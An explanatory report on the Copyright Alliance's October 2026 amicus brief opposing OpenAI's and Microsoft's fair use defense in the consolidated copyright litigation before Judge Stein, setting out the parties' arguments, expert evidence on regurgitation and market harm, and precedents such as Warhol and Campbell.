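# The Copyright Alliance's amicus brief against OpenAI's fair use defense (October 2026)

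## The lawsuit, the fair use test and the group behind the brief

The Copyright Alliance, an American trade and advocacy group for copyright owners, filed an amicus brief on October 29, 2026, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (No. 25-md-3143). The case is a set of lawsuits before Judge Sidney H. Stein of the federal district court in Manhattan. Authors and news publishers accuse OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft of copying their books and articles without permission to train AI models. The companies defend the copying as fair use, under a US law (17 U.S.C. § 107) that allows some copying without permission. They have asked Stein to rule for them on this defense without a trial, and the Alliance asks him to deny their motions.

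The Copyright Alliance (2026) announced the filing under the headline "Copyright Alliance Asks Court to Stop Generative AI's Stealing of Creative Works", which overstates the request. If Stein denies the motions, OpenAI and Microsoft lose a chance to win early, but they can keep training models and still raise fair use at trial. This account of the brief is based on its table of contents, list of authorities and opening lines, and on the Alliance's other writings.

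### From twelve lawsuits to one docket

The litigation began as separate suits. In the two best known, the Authors Guild, a writers' organization, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). By early 2025 there were twelve suits, four in Northern California and eight in New York. OpenAI asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges that can assign related suits to one judge for pretrial proceedings, to send them all to California. Nearly all the plaintiffs who responded opposed combining the suits. On April 3, 2025, the panel combined them but chose Manhattan, where Stein already had six of them (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, 2025, *Transfer Order*).

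The plaintiffs had objected that their claims differed. Book authors complained mainly that the companies used their works as training material. Newspapers made the same complaint and also said the models' output to users included verbatim passages and detailed summaries of their articles. Raw Story and The Intercept, two online news outlets, alleged instead that the companies had stripped author names, titles and copyright notices from articles, which a separate statute forbids. One suit sought to represent YouTube creators whose video transcripts went into the training data. The panel answered that every suit would need the same evidence about how the companies built and trained their models. Because the claims still differ, a fair use defense that succeeds against a novelist may fail against a newspaper.

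Stein has since allowed a wide range of claims to proceed. He refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's output itself infringes, because a reasonable jury could find some of it substantially similar to their books, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). In October 2025 he also allowed claims that OpenAI downloaded books from shadow libraries, which are websites that distribute pirated books. OpenAI had argued that these claims came too late, but Stein found that the authors had pleaded the underlying facts earlier, even though their theory of liability had changed, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Can't Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025).

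Stein dismissed a claim by Ziff Davis, a digital publisher that joined the litigation later. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI broke the law against circumventing technical protections when it ignored robots.txt, a file that websites use to ask automated crawlers to stay away. Stein dismissed the claim because robots.txt only makes a request and does not control access, according to Anna Kang (2026) in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Kang also notes that Stein has not yet certified the proposed class of book authors, which includes George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult.

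In September 2026 both sides moved for summary judgment, in which a judge may apply the law without a trial if the parties have no genuine dispute over any material fact. Fair use is a defense, so OpenAI and Microsoft must prove it, which makes the Alliance's task easier. The plaintiffs can defeat the companies' motions without proving that the copying was unfair if they show a genuine dispute over a fact on which the defense depends.

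In October, while briefs were still coming in, Stein struck a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human-written ones. Albanese (2026) reports in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that OpenAI's lawyers had said the study's author failed to disclose a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies any conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion to strike. The parties' last briefs were due on November 6, with oral argument to follow.

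In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, the law professor Matthew Sag explains that the decision will carry unusual weight because it will be the first on AI training and fair use by a court in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes New York. It will also be the first anywhere to address news publishers' claims.

### How training copies text

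A large language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to follow a given piece of text. It does this using internal numbers called parameters. The parties say that GPT-4, one of the OpenAI models in the case, has about 1.76 trillion of them. Training adjusts these parameters by having the model predict text in a large body of copied works.

The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation described the training process as the parties had explained it. The developer first stores encoded copies of the works in computer memory. The training program then repeatedly passes the text through the model with words hidden, compares the model's predictions with the actual words, and changes the parameters to reduce the difference. For example, if a novel contains the sentence "She locked the door and put the key in her pocket," the model receives everything before "pocket" and assigns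 a probability to each possible next word. If "pocket" gets a low probability, the program adjusts the parameters to raise it in that context. Repeating these small corrections over billions of passages enables the model to write fluent text of its own. Developers may then fine-tune the model by training it further on particular kinds of writing, so that it better mimics their content or style, or by using human feedback to encourage some behavior and discourage other behavior.

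The developer therefore copies a book well before the model produces anything, first when downloading it, then when adding it to a dataset, and again when the training program loads the text into memory. Lawyers call this intermediate copying, meaning copying as a step toward a product that need not show the copied work. The scale is very large; by April 2025 the defendants had handed over petabytes of training data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

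Both camps accept that this copying happens but disagree about how to describe it. Sag, who thinks training is fair use, grants that it starts with literal copying. But he says that a single work's influence on the finished model is typically microscopic and that the output seldom resembles any one source. He also grants that models memorize some text. His illustration uses a share of 0.001 percent, which would still be 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model trained on ten trillion.

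In an amicus brief of April 11, 2025 in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar suit by authors against the owner of Facebook, the Copyright Alliance (2025) called words such as "learning" and "training" a "mere euphemism" for copying. This is sound as a point about the law of reproduction, because the Copyright Act gives owners the exclusive right to reproduce their works in copies (17 U.S.C. § 106(1)), with no exception for copies that only a machine reads. It does not settle the case, because fair use excuses some copying and a court has to consider the purpose of the copying.

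### The four factors

Congress listed four factors in section 107 for courts to weigh. A court could apply them, for example, to a newspaper review that quotes 200 words from a new 90,000-word memoir.

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. The critic quotes the memoir in order to judge it, while the memoirist wrote it to tell the story of a life. A use with a further purpose or different character from the original is a transformative use, and this favors the critic. The newspaper sells copies, which counts somewhat the other way.
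2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Copyright protects imaginative writing more strongly than factual writing, and courts are more cautious about quotation from unpublished work. A published memoir mixes fact with personal expression, so this factor does little for either side.
3. The amount and substantiality of the portion used, in relation to the whole work. The critic took about 0.2 percent of the book. Quality matters as well as quantity, and 200 words that gave away the book's one great revelation would weigh more heavily.
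4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value. Hardly anyone will read the review as a replacement for the memoir. A savage review may ruin sales, but copyright law does not count that harm, because it comes from the criticism and not from a substitute for the book.

If the newspaper instead prints an entire chapter with one line of comment on top, its purpose is close to the memoir's own, the amount is large, and some readers will feel no need to buy the book. The newspaper has also taken the right to run an excerpt, which publishers commonly sell, without paying for it. The trade in these permissions is a licensing market, and lost license fees can count as harm under the fourth factor.

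Judges weigh the factors together, case by case, without a formula. Most of the argument over AI training concerns the first factor, the purpose of the copying, and the fourth, its effect on the market for or value of the copied works.

### The Copyright Alliance

In its Kadrey brief, the Copyright Alliance described itself as a nonpartisan, nonprofit "public interest and educational organization" under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. That section covers social welfare groups, which may lobby more freely than charities. The description of its legal form is accurate, but the Alliance is not disinterested. In the same passage, it gave its mission as advocating policies that "promote and preserve the value of copyright".

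The Alliance said it represents the copyright interests of more than 2 million individual creators and more than 15,000 organizations. They include photographers, writers, composers, journalists, filmmakers and software developers, along with the businesses that support them. The 2 million are not necessarily all members, because a group can represent the interests of people who have not joined it. Some members have built their own AI tools, and others have used AI for years or are just starting to explore it, but the Alliance did not say how many are in each group. The Alliance wants developers to license the works they train on, not to stop training, which is consistent with having members who build and use AI.

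The Copyright Alliance said its interest in *Kadrey* was that courts apply the Copyright Act properly. It also has a plainer interest, because if developers need permission to train on a work, the owner can charge for it or refuse. If training is fair use, the owner can no longer refuse, but can still sell convenient access to clean text or to material behind a paywall.

### How the Alliance arranged its argument

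The October 2026 brief has six parts. Four have counterparts in the Kadrey brief, which the Alliance wrote eighteen months earlier against a different company.

| Subject | Pages in the October 2026 brief | Pages in the Kadrey brief |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the use has a transformative purpose | 2–5 | 2–4 |
| Licensing markets | 5–7 | no separate part |
| The effect of *Warhol* on older fair use rulings | 7–8 | 5 |
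| Rulings on technologies other than AI | 8–13 | 5–11 |
| Rulings in AI cases | 13–16 (*Kadrey* and *Bartz*) | 11–14 (earlier cases) |
| Pirated sources | 16–17 | no separate part |

*Warhol* is the Supreme Court's 2023 fair use decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. The biggest change between the two briefs comes from *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the June 2025 decisions in which two California judges largely sided with AI developers on training itself. In April 2025 the Alliance could tell a judge that courts in other AI cases had found the developers' favorite precedents distinguishable or inapplicable. By October 2026 it had to counter two rulings that went against it, one of them in the case where it had filed its earlier brief.

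Licensing and piracy are also more prominent in this brief, with a part each. In the Kadrey brief, both appeared in a single sentence of the argument about purpose, where the Alliance said that Meta had not justified copying from pirate websites or ignoring the licenses that owners offered. The longest part is still the one on older technology cases, at about five pages. The Alliance did not devote a part to the second or third factor.

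The Kadrey brief opened by arguing that past fair use decisions can guide a court but do not determine the outcome, even where the technology is similar. That argument also applies to the new brief. It is useful against a defendant who relies on a line of favorable precedents, but it also works against the Alliance, since a judge who takes it seriously will hesitate to declare AI training unfair in general.

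### Fifty-six friends of the court

An amicus ("friend of the court") brief is a filing by a non-party meant to help the court decide. Private groups need the judge's permission to file one, and PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) describes dozens of them asking for it between October 28 and 30. The federal government does not need permission. *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI*, by the law firm Sterne Kessler, explains that the Justice Department had already filed a statement on September 1 supporting broad fair use for training and warning that a contrary ruling would help foreign rivals.

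Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs on November 6. Kang, who writes for Authors Alliance, a group that filed on the defendants' side, thinks this is probably a record for a copyright case at the trial level. She counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither side.

The Alliance's own count, which Harfield (2026) gave on November 3 in *Majority of 'In Re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation' Amicus Briefs...*, was lower, at 52. She was counting briefs filed "last week", the week of the October 30 deadline, while Stein's approval three days later covered 56 in all. At least one of the others seems to have been filed earlier, since the brief that the writer Kevin Kelly joined for the defendants is number 2112 on the docket and the others that Hendrix links to start at 2304. Albanese, who read all 52, counted 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and 8 neutral.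 The plaintiffs' side therefore had exactly half at the time, slightly short of the majority claimed in Harfield's headline. Its share of the later total was just under 52 percent.

On the Alliance's side, Hendrix lists the Association of American Publishers, the main recording and music publishing associations, the actors' and screenwriters' unions, PEN America and ProPublica, along with the filmmaker Ken Burns and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The defendants' supporters include the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), library associations, technology trade groups and the AI companies Midjourney and Runway. Both camps are mixed. Authors Alliance speaks for writers who favor broad fair use, and a group of AI startups backed the plaintiffs.

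"Neither party" is also a loose category. Sag filed in support of neither side but argues that training is highly transformative, while leaving open whether using shadow libraries should count against OpenAI. The Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency, said in their joint brief that they advocated no outcome, but their argument that licenses for AI training are workable helps the plaintiffs. More of the 56 briefs addressed licensing than any other issue, according to a breakdown that Kang cites from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that also filed for the defendants. At least 44 briefs addressed the next most common issue, market dilution, which is the theory that a flood of AI-made works harms the market for originals without copying any one of them.

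## What each side asks the court to decide

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft asked Stein to hold that training on the plaintiffs' works is fair use. The Alliance wants him to deny their motions. A ruling in their favor would leave only side issues, such as claims about particular ChatGPT answers. The authors and the news publishers filed their own motions asking him to hold that the training is not fair use. On each motion, Stein must read disputed evidence in favor of the side that did not file it, so he could deny them all and send the case to trial.

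OpenAI wrote one memorandum for the book cases (OpenAI, 2026) and another for the news cases, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). For purposes of its motion, the company does not dispute that it used at least one of the authors' 212 books for pretraining, the main stage of training. The dispute covers seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini.

### OpenAI on the purpose of training

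On the first factor, OpenAI argues that it used the books for a different purpose from the one they were written for. The authors wrote them for people to read and enjoy, while the company used them to extract linguistic patterns, general concepts and facts, none of which copyright protects. Its best evidence is that its main measure of a model's progress is how well the model predicts text set aside from training. A model that had merely memorized its books would do well on those books and badly on unseen text. OpenAI compares the score on unseen text to a student's result on a real exam after many practice papers.

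This is good evidence of what the engineers were trying to improve. It does not address the authors' main complaint, because a model that is better at predicting unfamiliar novels is also better at writing new ones.

OpenAI relies most on *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 Second Circuit decision that let Google scan millions of books for a search tool. It also relies on *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, the only two decisions on training language models with books, and on *Romanova v. Amilus*, a 2025 Second Circuit case. OpenAI reads *Romanova* as approving copying that gives the public useful information without giving it access to the copy. It cites *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court let Google reuse software code in Android phones, for the principle that copying is more likely to be fair when it helps other people create new things.

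For news, OpenAI argues that nobody owns facts, so the Times cannot stop ChatGPT from telling a user who the new music director of the New York Philharmonic is, even if the Times reported it first.

### How often the models repeat their sources

OpenAI has to show that its models rarely reproduce the works. Engineers call this kind of failure, in which a model reproduces a work, regurgitation. Experts on both sides searched records of real conversations for examples. Microsoft (2026) cites a similar search of Copilot, its chatbot.

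| Who searched | Works | Conversations | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Books | 20 million on ChatGPT | 14 |
| The authors' side | Books | 108 million on ChatGPT | 31 |
| OpenAI's expert | News articles | 20 million on ChatGPT | 24 |
| The authors' expert | Books | 8.2 million on Copilot | 24 |

OpenAI's search for the books found fourteen matches. Twelve had 32 words or fewer, and the longest had 122. OpenAI puts the rate at 0.00007 percent of conversations.

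That percentage shows that regurgitation is rare in ordinary use, but not how much of a book the models could reproduce for someone who wanted the text. Most people who use ChatGPT are asking about recipes, homework or computer code, and they would not get a passage from a John Grisham novel no matter how much of it the model had memorized.

In laboratory tests, the authors' expert, Shawn Shan, asked the models more than 5.3 million times to continue passages from the books. OpenAI says that 0.53 percent of the attempts produced matching text. The longest match was 1,899 words of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6 percent of the novel, and OpenAI points out that anyone can read that passage in Amazon's Kindle sample. The authors instead cite 437 verbatim passages from 43 of the 212 books, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors'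 case fell* (2026). Both descriptions can be accurate. About one book in five produced matching text, but only three excerpts exceeded 300 words, all from one Martin book.

Experts for three of the news plaintiffs used over 250 million prompts and special settings that ordinary ChatGPT users do not have. OpenAI says they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of those publishers' works, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each affected work. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works altogether, so a small share can still mean many articles.

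OpenAI presents regurgitation as an accident that it tries to prevent. Models tend to memorize text that appears many times in the training data, so the company removes duplicates. It also adjusts training to discourage memorization and teaches finished models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Finally, a filter compares each answer with a list of sequences that the models were especially likely to repeat. The list covers only part of the training data because checking every answer against all of it would take too long.

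### Whole copies of creative and factual works

OpenAI spends little time on the second factor, the nature of the work. It accepts that the books contain creative expression but says it copied them to reach the unprotected patterns underneath. Its argument is stronger for news, which is more factual. But its examples are easy cases, including sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals. A long investigative article also contains facts, but copyright protects the reporter's wording and structure as expression.

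The third factor, the amount used, seems to weigh against OpenAI because it copied entire books. OpenAI answers that the court should look mainly at how much text reaches the public, and that a model needs enormous amounts of text to learn general patterns. If Judge Stein agrees, the third factor will depend largely on the evidence that OpenAI's models reproduce text they were trained on.

### Sales, web traffic and license fees

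On the fourth factor, market harm, OpenAI argues that nobody who wants to read Jonathan Franzen's 576-page novel *The Corrections* will settle for a short ChatGPT summary. Wikipedia and Goodreads already offer free summaries, and Martin's own website links to chapter-by-chapter ones.

OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, examined sales of the authors' books before and after the company launched its products and found no systematic decline. He then compared more than 100 of the books with a control group that OpenAI had not used for training, and found no statistically significant difference in sales trends. The authors criticize his work, but OpenAI says they offer no empirical analysis of their own. Leonard left some titles out of the comparison, partly because they sold too few copies, so his result is stronger for established authors than for obscure ones.

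For the news cases, the economist Avi Goldfarb studied individual users and found that starting to use ChatGPT did not reduce their visits to the publishers' websites. He had too little data to do this for The Intercept or the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he looked at their overall traffic instead and again found no effect. OpenAI adds that the Times has record revenue and passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025. This is weaker evidence than Goldfarb's study, because the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. Few people cancel a newspaper subscription because a chatbot can tell them about old news, and OpenAI notes that more than 95 percent of the Times works at issue predate the company's founding in 2015 and two-thirds predate 1981.

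OpenAI rejects two other kinds of harm as a matter of law: market dilution, which it regards as ordinary competition from new books, and lost license fees. It calls the licensing argument circular because the owner in every fair use case has lost a fee for the disputed use, so if that loss counted, the fourth factor would always favor the owner. It also argues that negotiating with individual authors would cost far more than any single book adds to a model. OpenAI expects the plaintiffs to cite licenses that it and other companies have signed, and says these do not change the analysis.

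### Two further issues in the news cases

The news publishers also object to a feature that OpenAI calls Browse, which searches the web when a user asks for current information. If someone asks when the Museum of Modern Art opens today, ChatGPT writes a search query, gets results and may fetch web pages. It then writes an answer from relevant excerpts, with links. Browse makes new copies after training has ended, so a ruling that training is fair use would not settle this objection.

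OpenAI argues that Browse is fair use because it extracts facts and puts them in new words. Failing that, it argues that the publishers gave implied permission, since it announced the name of its web crawler and explained how to block it with robots.txt, yet the Times waited nearly a year to do so. This second argument gives robots.txt more weight than it had in Ziff Davis's failed claim, where Stein treated the file as a mere request. The two positions are compatible, since ignoring a request is different from bypassing an access control, and silence after fair notice can sometimes amount to consent. But the implied permission argument covers only copies that OpenAI made before a publisher blocked the crawler.

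The other issue is the claim that OpenAI stripped bylines and copyright notices from articles. OpenAI answers that its software lost some of this information as a side effect of pulling readable text out of web page code. The statute requires intentional removal, and OpenAI argues that knowing about a side effect is not enough.

### Where Microsoft differs

Microsoft makes the same basic fair use argument in its brief on the book cases, which it asked Stein to read before its brief on the news cases. It also has a defense of its own, which starts from the fact that OpenAI trained the models. Under Second Circuit law, a party directly infringes only if its own conduct caused the copy. Microsoft says it had no part in obtaining the books that OpenAI downloaded from Library Genesis (LibGen), a shadow library, and so cannot be directly liable for those downloads even if they were illegal.

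Microsoft gave OpenAI parts of the index behind its Bing search engine, but says the evidence is inconclusive on whether those parts included the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert identified 8 works in an earlier transfer and 24 in a later one. Microsoft argues that, in any case, transferring the data was a step toward training and is fair use for the same reason training is.

The authors also want to hold Microsoft responsible for OpenAI's conduct. One of their theories is contributory infringement, which means knowingly helping someone else infringe. Microsoft filed a separate motion against that claim, arguing that the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* rules it out.

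Microsoft emphasizes two appeals court cases about video games, *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, more than OpenAI does. In both, companies copied software to learn how it worked and then built compatible products. Microsoft says OpenAI likewise reverse engineered language. It also argues that a company may pay to license training material merely to avoid the cost and risk of a lawsuit, so the payments do not prove that copyright owners have a right to them.

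The company also presented its own sales evidence in a November 23 filing, according to Entangled Text. It told the court that print sales of 125 of the books, all published before 2017, declined more slowly after the release of ChatGPT and Copilot than before. This fits Leonard's findings. But sales of older books usually fall quickly at first and more slowly later, so a slower decline does not by itself rule out harm.

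### The authors' motion

The authors seek partial summary judgment on 194 books. Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) divides the defendants' conduct into downloading, training and distribution, and argues that the court must judge each separately. The public version redacts many details, including the number of books OpenAI downloaded.

According to the account of the downloads, an OpenAI employee took books from LibGen in October and November 2018, and two others later downloaded more. When OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, it changed the internal names "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" to "Books1" and "Books2". It deleted the files in the summer of 2022 over legal concerns, and the authors say it has never deleted any other training collection. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from LibGen, so the parties mainly disagree about whether that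 source matters legally. The authors say taking a book without paying is unfair whatever OpenAI does with it afterward, while OpenAI says the download was part of a single fair use.

On training, the authors argue that OpenAI meant its models to compete with writers. Their most vivid evidence comes from Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired in 2022 to improve its models' writing. In 2025 he posted that his "research mission" was to get GPT models to finish Martin's incomplete series *A Song of Ice and Fire*. Authors Guild also quotes him as calling the displacement of authors "acceptable economic disruption". The posts support the authors' argument, but they come from one employee and were written after OpenAI had released all seven models in the case. The authors also say that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, admitted in May 2020, closer to when GPT-3 was trained, that such models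 could substitute for writers' work. The public version of their brief does not give his words in full.

The authors' second argument on training is that OpenAI did not need their books. They say the defendants' own experts and witnesses concede that a company could build a working general-purpose model without the books. They rely on a 2001 decision by Stein himself, *Byrne v. British Broadcasting Corporation*. The BBC had used a copyrighted song in a program about Irish politics, and Stein wrote that the existence of "equally informative non-infringing alternatives" would count against the BBC.

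The answer here may depend on whether the court considers each book separately or the collection as a whole. A developer can nearly always do without any single book, so considering each one separately would favor the authors, while considering the whole collection would favor OpenAI, which says it needed a vast and varied body of text. The authors anticipate this argument and say that such a body of text did not have to include copyrighted books.

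To show market harm, the Copyright Alliance cites more than 120 public licensing agreements between content owners and AI companies and says total payments exceed $1 billion. It also claims market dilution. It argues that sales figures aren't needed to defeat fair use, because the Second Circuit allows courts to draw logical inferences about harm. That is a useful answer to Leonard and Goldfarb, but harm is harder to infer when the other side has measured the effect and found none.

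The distribution claim is the hardest to assess from outside because much of the supporting evidence is under seal. The Authors Guild (2026) accused OpenAI and Microsoft of "trading the books between them as currency" when it announced the motion. OpenAI replies that the authors never included this claim in their complaint, and that any transfer served the same purpose as training.

Finally, the authors ask Stein to hold Microsoft vicariously liable, meaning liable for infringement it had the power to supervise and profited from. They point to agreements under which Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI. They do not seek an immediate ruling on contributory infringement, which they say depends on disputed facts.

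The news publishers filed their own motion, arguing that AI answers replace their articles. They quoted Microsoft's lead counsel as saying that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" instead of just listing links, according to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026). The remark supports their claim that readers no longer need to click, but it does not show that the answers copy protected wording, which is the point OpenAI contests.

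### The government's statement of interest

Three days before these motions, the United States (2026) filed a statement of interest, a document giving a court the government's view of a case to which it is not a party. The Justice Department cited national security and the risk of helping foreign rivals as reasons for filing. It also feared that, if developers had to license training material, only the largest technology companies could afford the fees, and much of the money would go to old media companies with large archives. The government took no position on whether licensing on this scale is feasible.

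The government's central legal argument is that training and outputs are separate uses. It relies on *Warhol*, in which the Supreme Court said that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. The government argues that training shows nothing to the public. If ChatGPT later reproduces a Times article, the Times can sue over that answer, but the answer does not make the earlier training unfair. The government cites Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It says that if learning and later writing were one use, she would have owed Hemingway damages whenever she published.

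The government does not consistently separate training from outputs. It cites translations, edited emails and help with scientific research as reasons training is valuable, but says future outputs are irrelevant to training when it discusses harm. A court could reasonably count both the benefits and the harms of outputs, or neither. Counting only the benefits makes the fourth fair use factor, market harm, much easier for OpenAI.

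The government's argument also partly works against OpenAI, which needs the court to consider training separately from outputs but together with downloading. The government describes acquiring the data as a separate stage that may raise different copyright questions, and it confines its argument to training. That leaves open the authors' claim that downloading from LibGen was a separate and unfair use.

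According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026), the statement does not bind Stein, but it appears to be the federal government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases and gives defendants an official policy to cite. OpenAI has already quoted it among 20 supporting briefs, according to Rijo. The government is not united, however. In May 2025 a Copyright Office report treated fair use in AI training as a question of fact that depends on matters such as the source of the works and the available licenses. The Justice Department told Stein that he owes that report no deference. It cited *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves, but Stein can apply the same principle to the Justice Department's own views.

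### Where the motions stand

The news publishers filed a 76-page opposition on October 23, arguing that neither training nor web retrieval is fair use and that they gave no implied license, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The filings came later than the Authors Guild originally expected, which was early October for opposition briefs and early November for replies. Microsoft filed on November 23, more than two weeks after the date previously set for the last briefs.

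OpenAI has asked for oral argument. Coverage through November 24 mentions no date for it and no ruling on any of the motions. Stein can divide the case, for example by ruling for OpenAI on training while sending the claims about the LibGen downloads or the Browse feature to trial.

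## Whether AI training has a transformative purpose

The Alliance argues that AI training has no transformative purpose, and that a judge who finds one should not treat it as settling the case. It made the same argument in the Kadrey brief about Llama, Meta's language model. Its reasoning there rests mainly on two Supreme Court decisions, one about a rap song and one about a magazine cover.

### A rap song and a magazine cover

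The rap group 2 Live Crew borrowed some of the words and music of Roy Orbison and William Dees's 1964 ballad "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a song called "Pretty Woman", and the publisher, Acuff-Rose Music, sued. An appeals court ruled out fair use because the group's song was commercial and borrowed too much. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). It held that commercial character is only one element to weigh, and that the appeals court had paid too little attention to the nature of parody. It sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the song was fair use.

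For the first factor, courts still use the test from *Campbell*, which asks whether the new work merely takes the place of the original or adds something new, "with a further purpose or different character". The Court also distinguished parody from satire. A parody makes fun of the song it copies, so it has to copy some of it for anyone to get the joke. Satire makes fun of something else, so a comedian who mocks Congress to Orbison's tune needs a reason for borrowing it, since he could have picked another tune or written one.

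The next case concerned a photograph of the musician Prince. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer, Lynn Goldsmith, $400 to let an artist use it as a reference for one illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made the illustration and 15 other works from the photograph. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine publisher Condé Nast paid the Andy Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put one of those works, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a tribute issue, for which Goldsmith received nothing. *People* paid her $1,000 to use one of her photographs in its own tribute.

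In the Supreme Court's *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), seven of the nine justices held that the first fair use factor favored Goldsmith, and they did not rule on the other three. The Foundation argued that Warhol had given Goldsmith's photograph a new meaning by making Prince look like an icon. The Court accepted that people could see the picture that way. But the Foundation had licensed the picture as a portrait to illustrate a magazine story about Prince, which was the same purpose that Goldsmith's own photographs served.

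The Court's general rule is that if a commercial use has the same purpose as the original, or a very similar one, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has "some other justification". The Foundation's use was so close to the photograph's typical use that the Court required a "particularly compelling justification". The Foundation had none, because it was not enough that the photograph helped convey a new message.

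In its Kadrey brief, the Copyright Alliance combined these two statements, writing that the copier needs a "particularly compelling" justification whenever a commercial use has the same purpose as the original, or a highly similar one. That is stricter than the Court's general rule. The difference matters here because a chatbot's answer usually competes with any given book much less directly than *Orange Prince* competed with Goldsmith's photographs.

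### How far to follow the copying

The Alliance argues that courts look at the ultimate purpose of copying, not just the purpose of an intermediate step. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), a search engine copied photographs and shrank them into thumbnails. The court considered why the company displayed the thumbnails, not why it shrank the pictures. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), a company archived students' papers, and the court considered the plagiarism checks that the archive made possible. The Alliance also cites *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, in which the Second Circuit refused to treat photocopying as research just because a research company did it. On this view, training is an intermediate step, and its purpose is the text that the finished model generates.

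OpenAI accepts some of this. To defend its downloads from LibGen, it asks Stein to judge its conduct as a whole by its "ultimate purpose". It points out that in the Google case, the Second Circuit did not ask whether scanning books was transformative on its own. It also says its ultimate goal was general-purpose software that can "interpret and output natural human language". Because OpenAI relies on the finished product to justify the downloads, it can't easily ask the court to ignore the product's output.

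Still, the Alliance's examples help it less than they seem to. The copier won in both *Arriba* and *iParadigms*, but both services also used the copied work in the final step. Arriba showed users a small version of the photograph, and iParadigms compared new papers with the archived ones. By contrast, a novel in ChatGPT's training data affects an answer only through the small changes it made to the model's parameters, mixed with changes from everything else in the training data. The connection between copying one book and producing any particular answer is therefore much looser.

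*Warhol* also limits the Alliance's argument. The Court considered only the 2016 sale to Condé Nast and expressed no opinion on whether making the pictures was fair use. The Justice Department relies on this to separate training from outputs. But the Court also wrote that the first factor concerns "the reasons for" the copying, and developers train a model so that it can do things.

Sag takes a middle position in a September blog post on the government's filing. He agrees that training and outputs are distinct uses, but says what a developer does with outputs can affect whether the training was fair. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably writes new stories closely reproducing J.K. Rowling's characters and plots. He says it would be artificial to claim that we can learn nothing from these stories about the copying that made them possible. His position fits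 *Warhol* better than completely separating training from outputs, because it considers each use separately but still takes into account why the developer copied the books.

### How broadly to describe the purpose

The Alliance next claims that a language model's ultimate purpose is to generate "output that serves the same purpose" as the works it copied. Most of the argument depends on this claim. It is true of some output, since a user can ask for a short story and read it for pleasure. But later in the Kadrey brief, when it discusses *Arriba*, the Alliance says only that the purposes are "often the same", and it gives no figures for how often.

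Whether two works share a purpose depends on how broadly one describes it. In *Warhol*, the Court described the use as illustrating a magazine about Prince with a portrait of Prince. It declined to define the purpose more broadly as commercial licensing, which both Goldsmith and the Foundation did. It also considered a narrower description, in which the Foundation's portrait showed Prince somewhat differently from Goldsmith's, but decided that this difference was too small to help the Foundation.

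By that standard, "text that informs or entertains" is too broad, because it covers both a tax guide and a ghost story. CCIA, a technology trade group, made a similar objection in a California case about the company Mosaic's language models. Its *Brief of the Computer and Communications Industry Association* (2026) accuses the authors in that case of treating a use as non-transformative whenever the technology could produce works in the same general category as the originals. According to CCIA, this "inverts the inquiry", because the decision in *Warhol* depended on the two uses being identical.

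CCIA describes the purpose of training too narrowly when it says that novels are for reading, while training derives statistical parameters that no human can read. Developers want those parameters for what the models can do after training, such as translating languages and analyzing clinical trials, which CCIA itself praises. But that usefulness is not enough to make training transformative. As the Authors Guild reminds Stein, the Second Circuit held in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust*, a 2014 case about a searchable library of scanned books, that an "invaluable contribution" to science or the arts does not make a use transformative.

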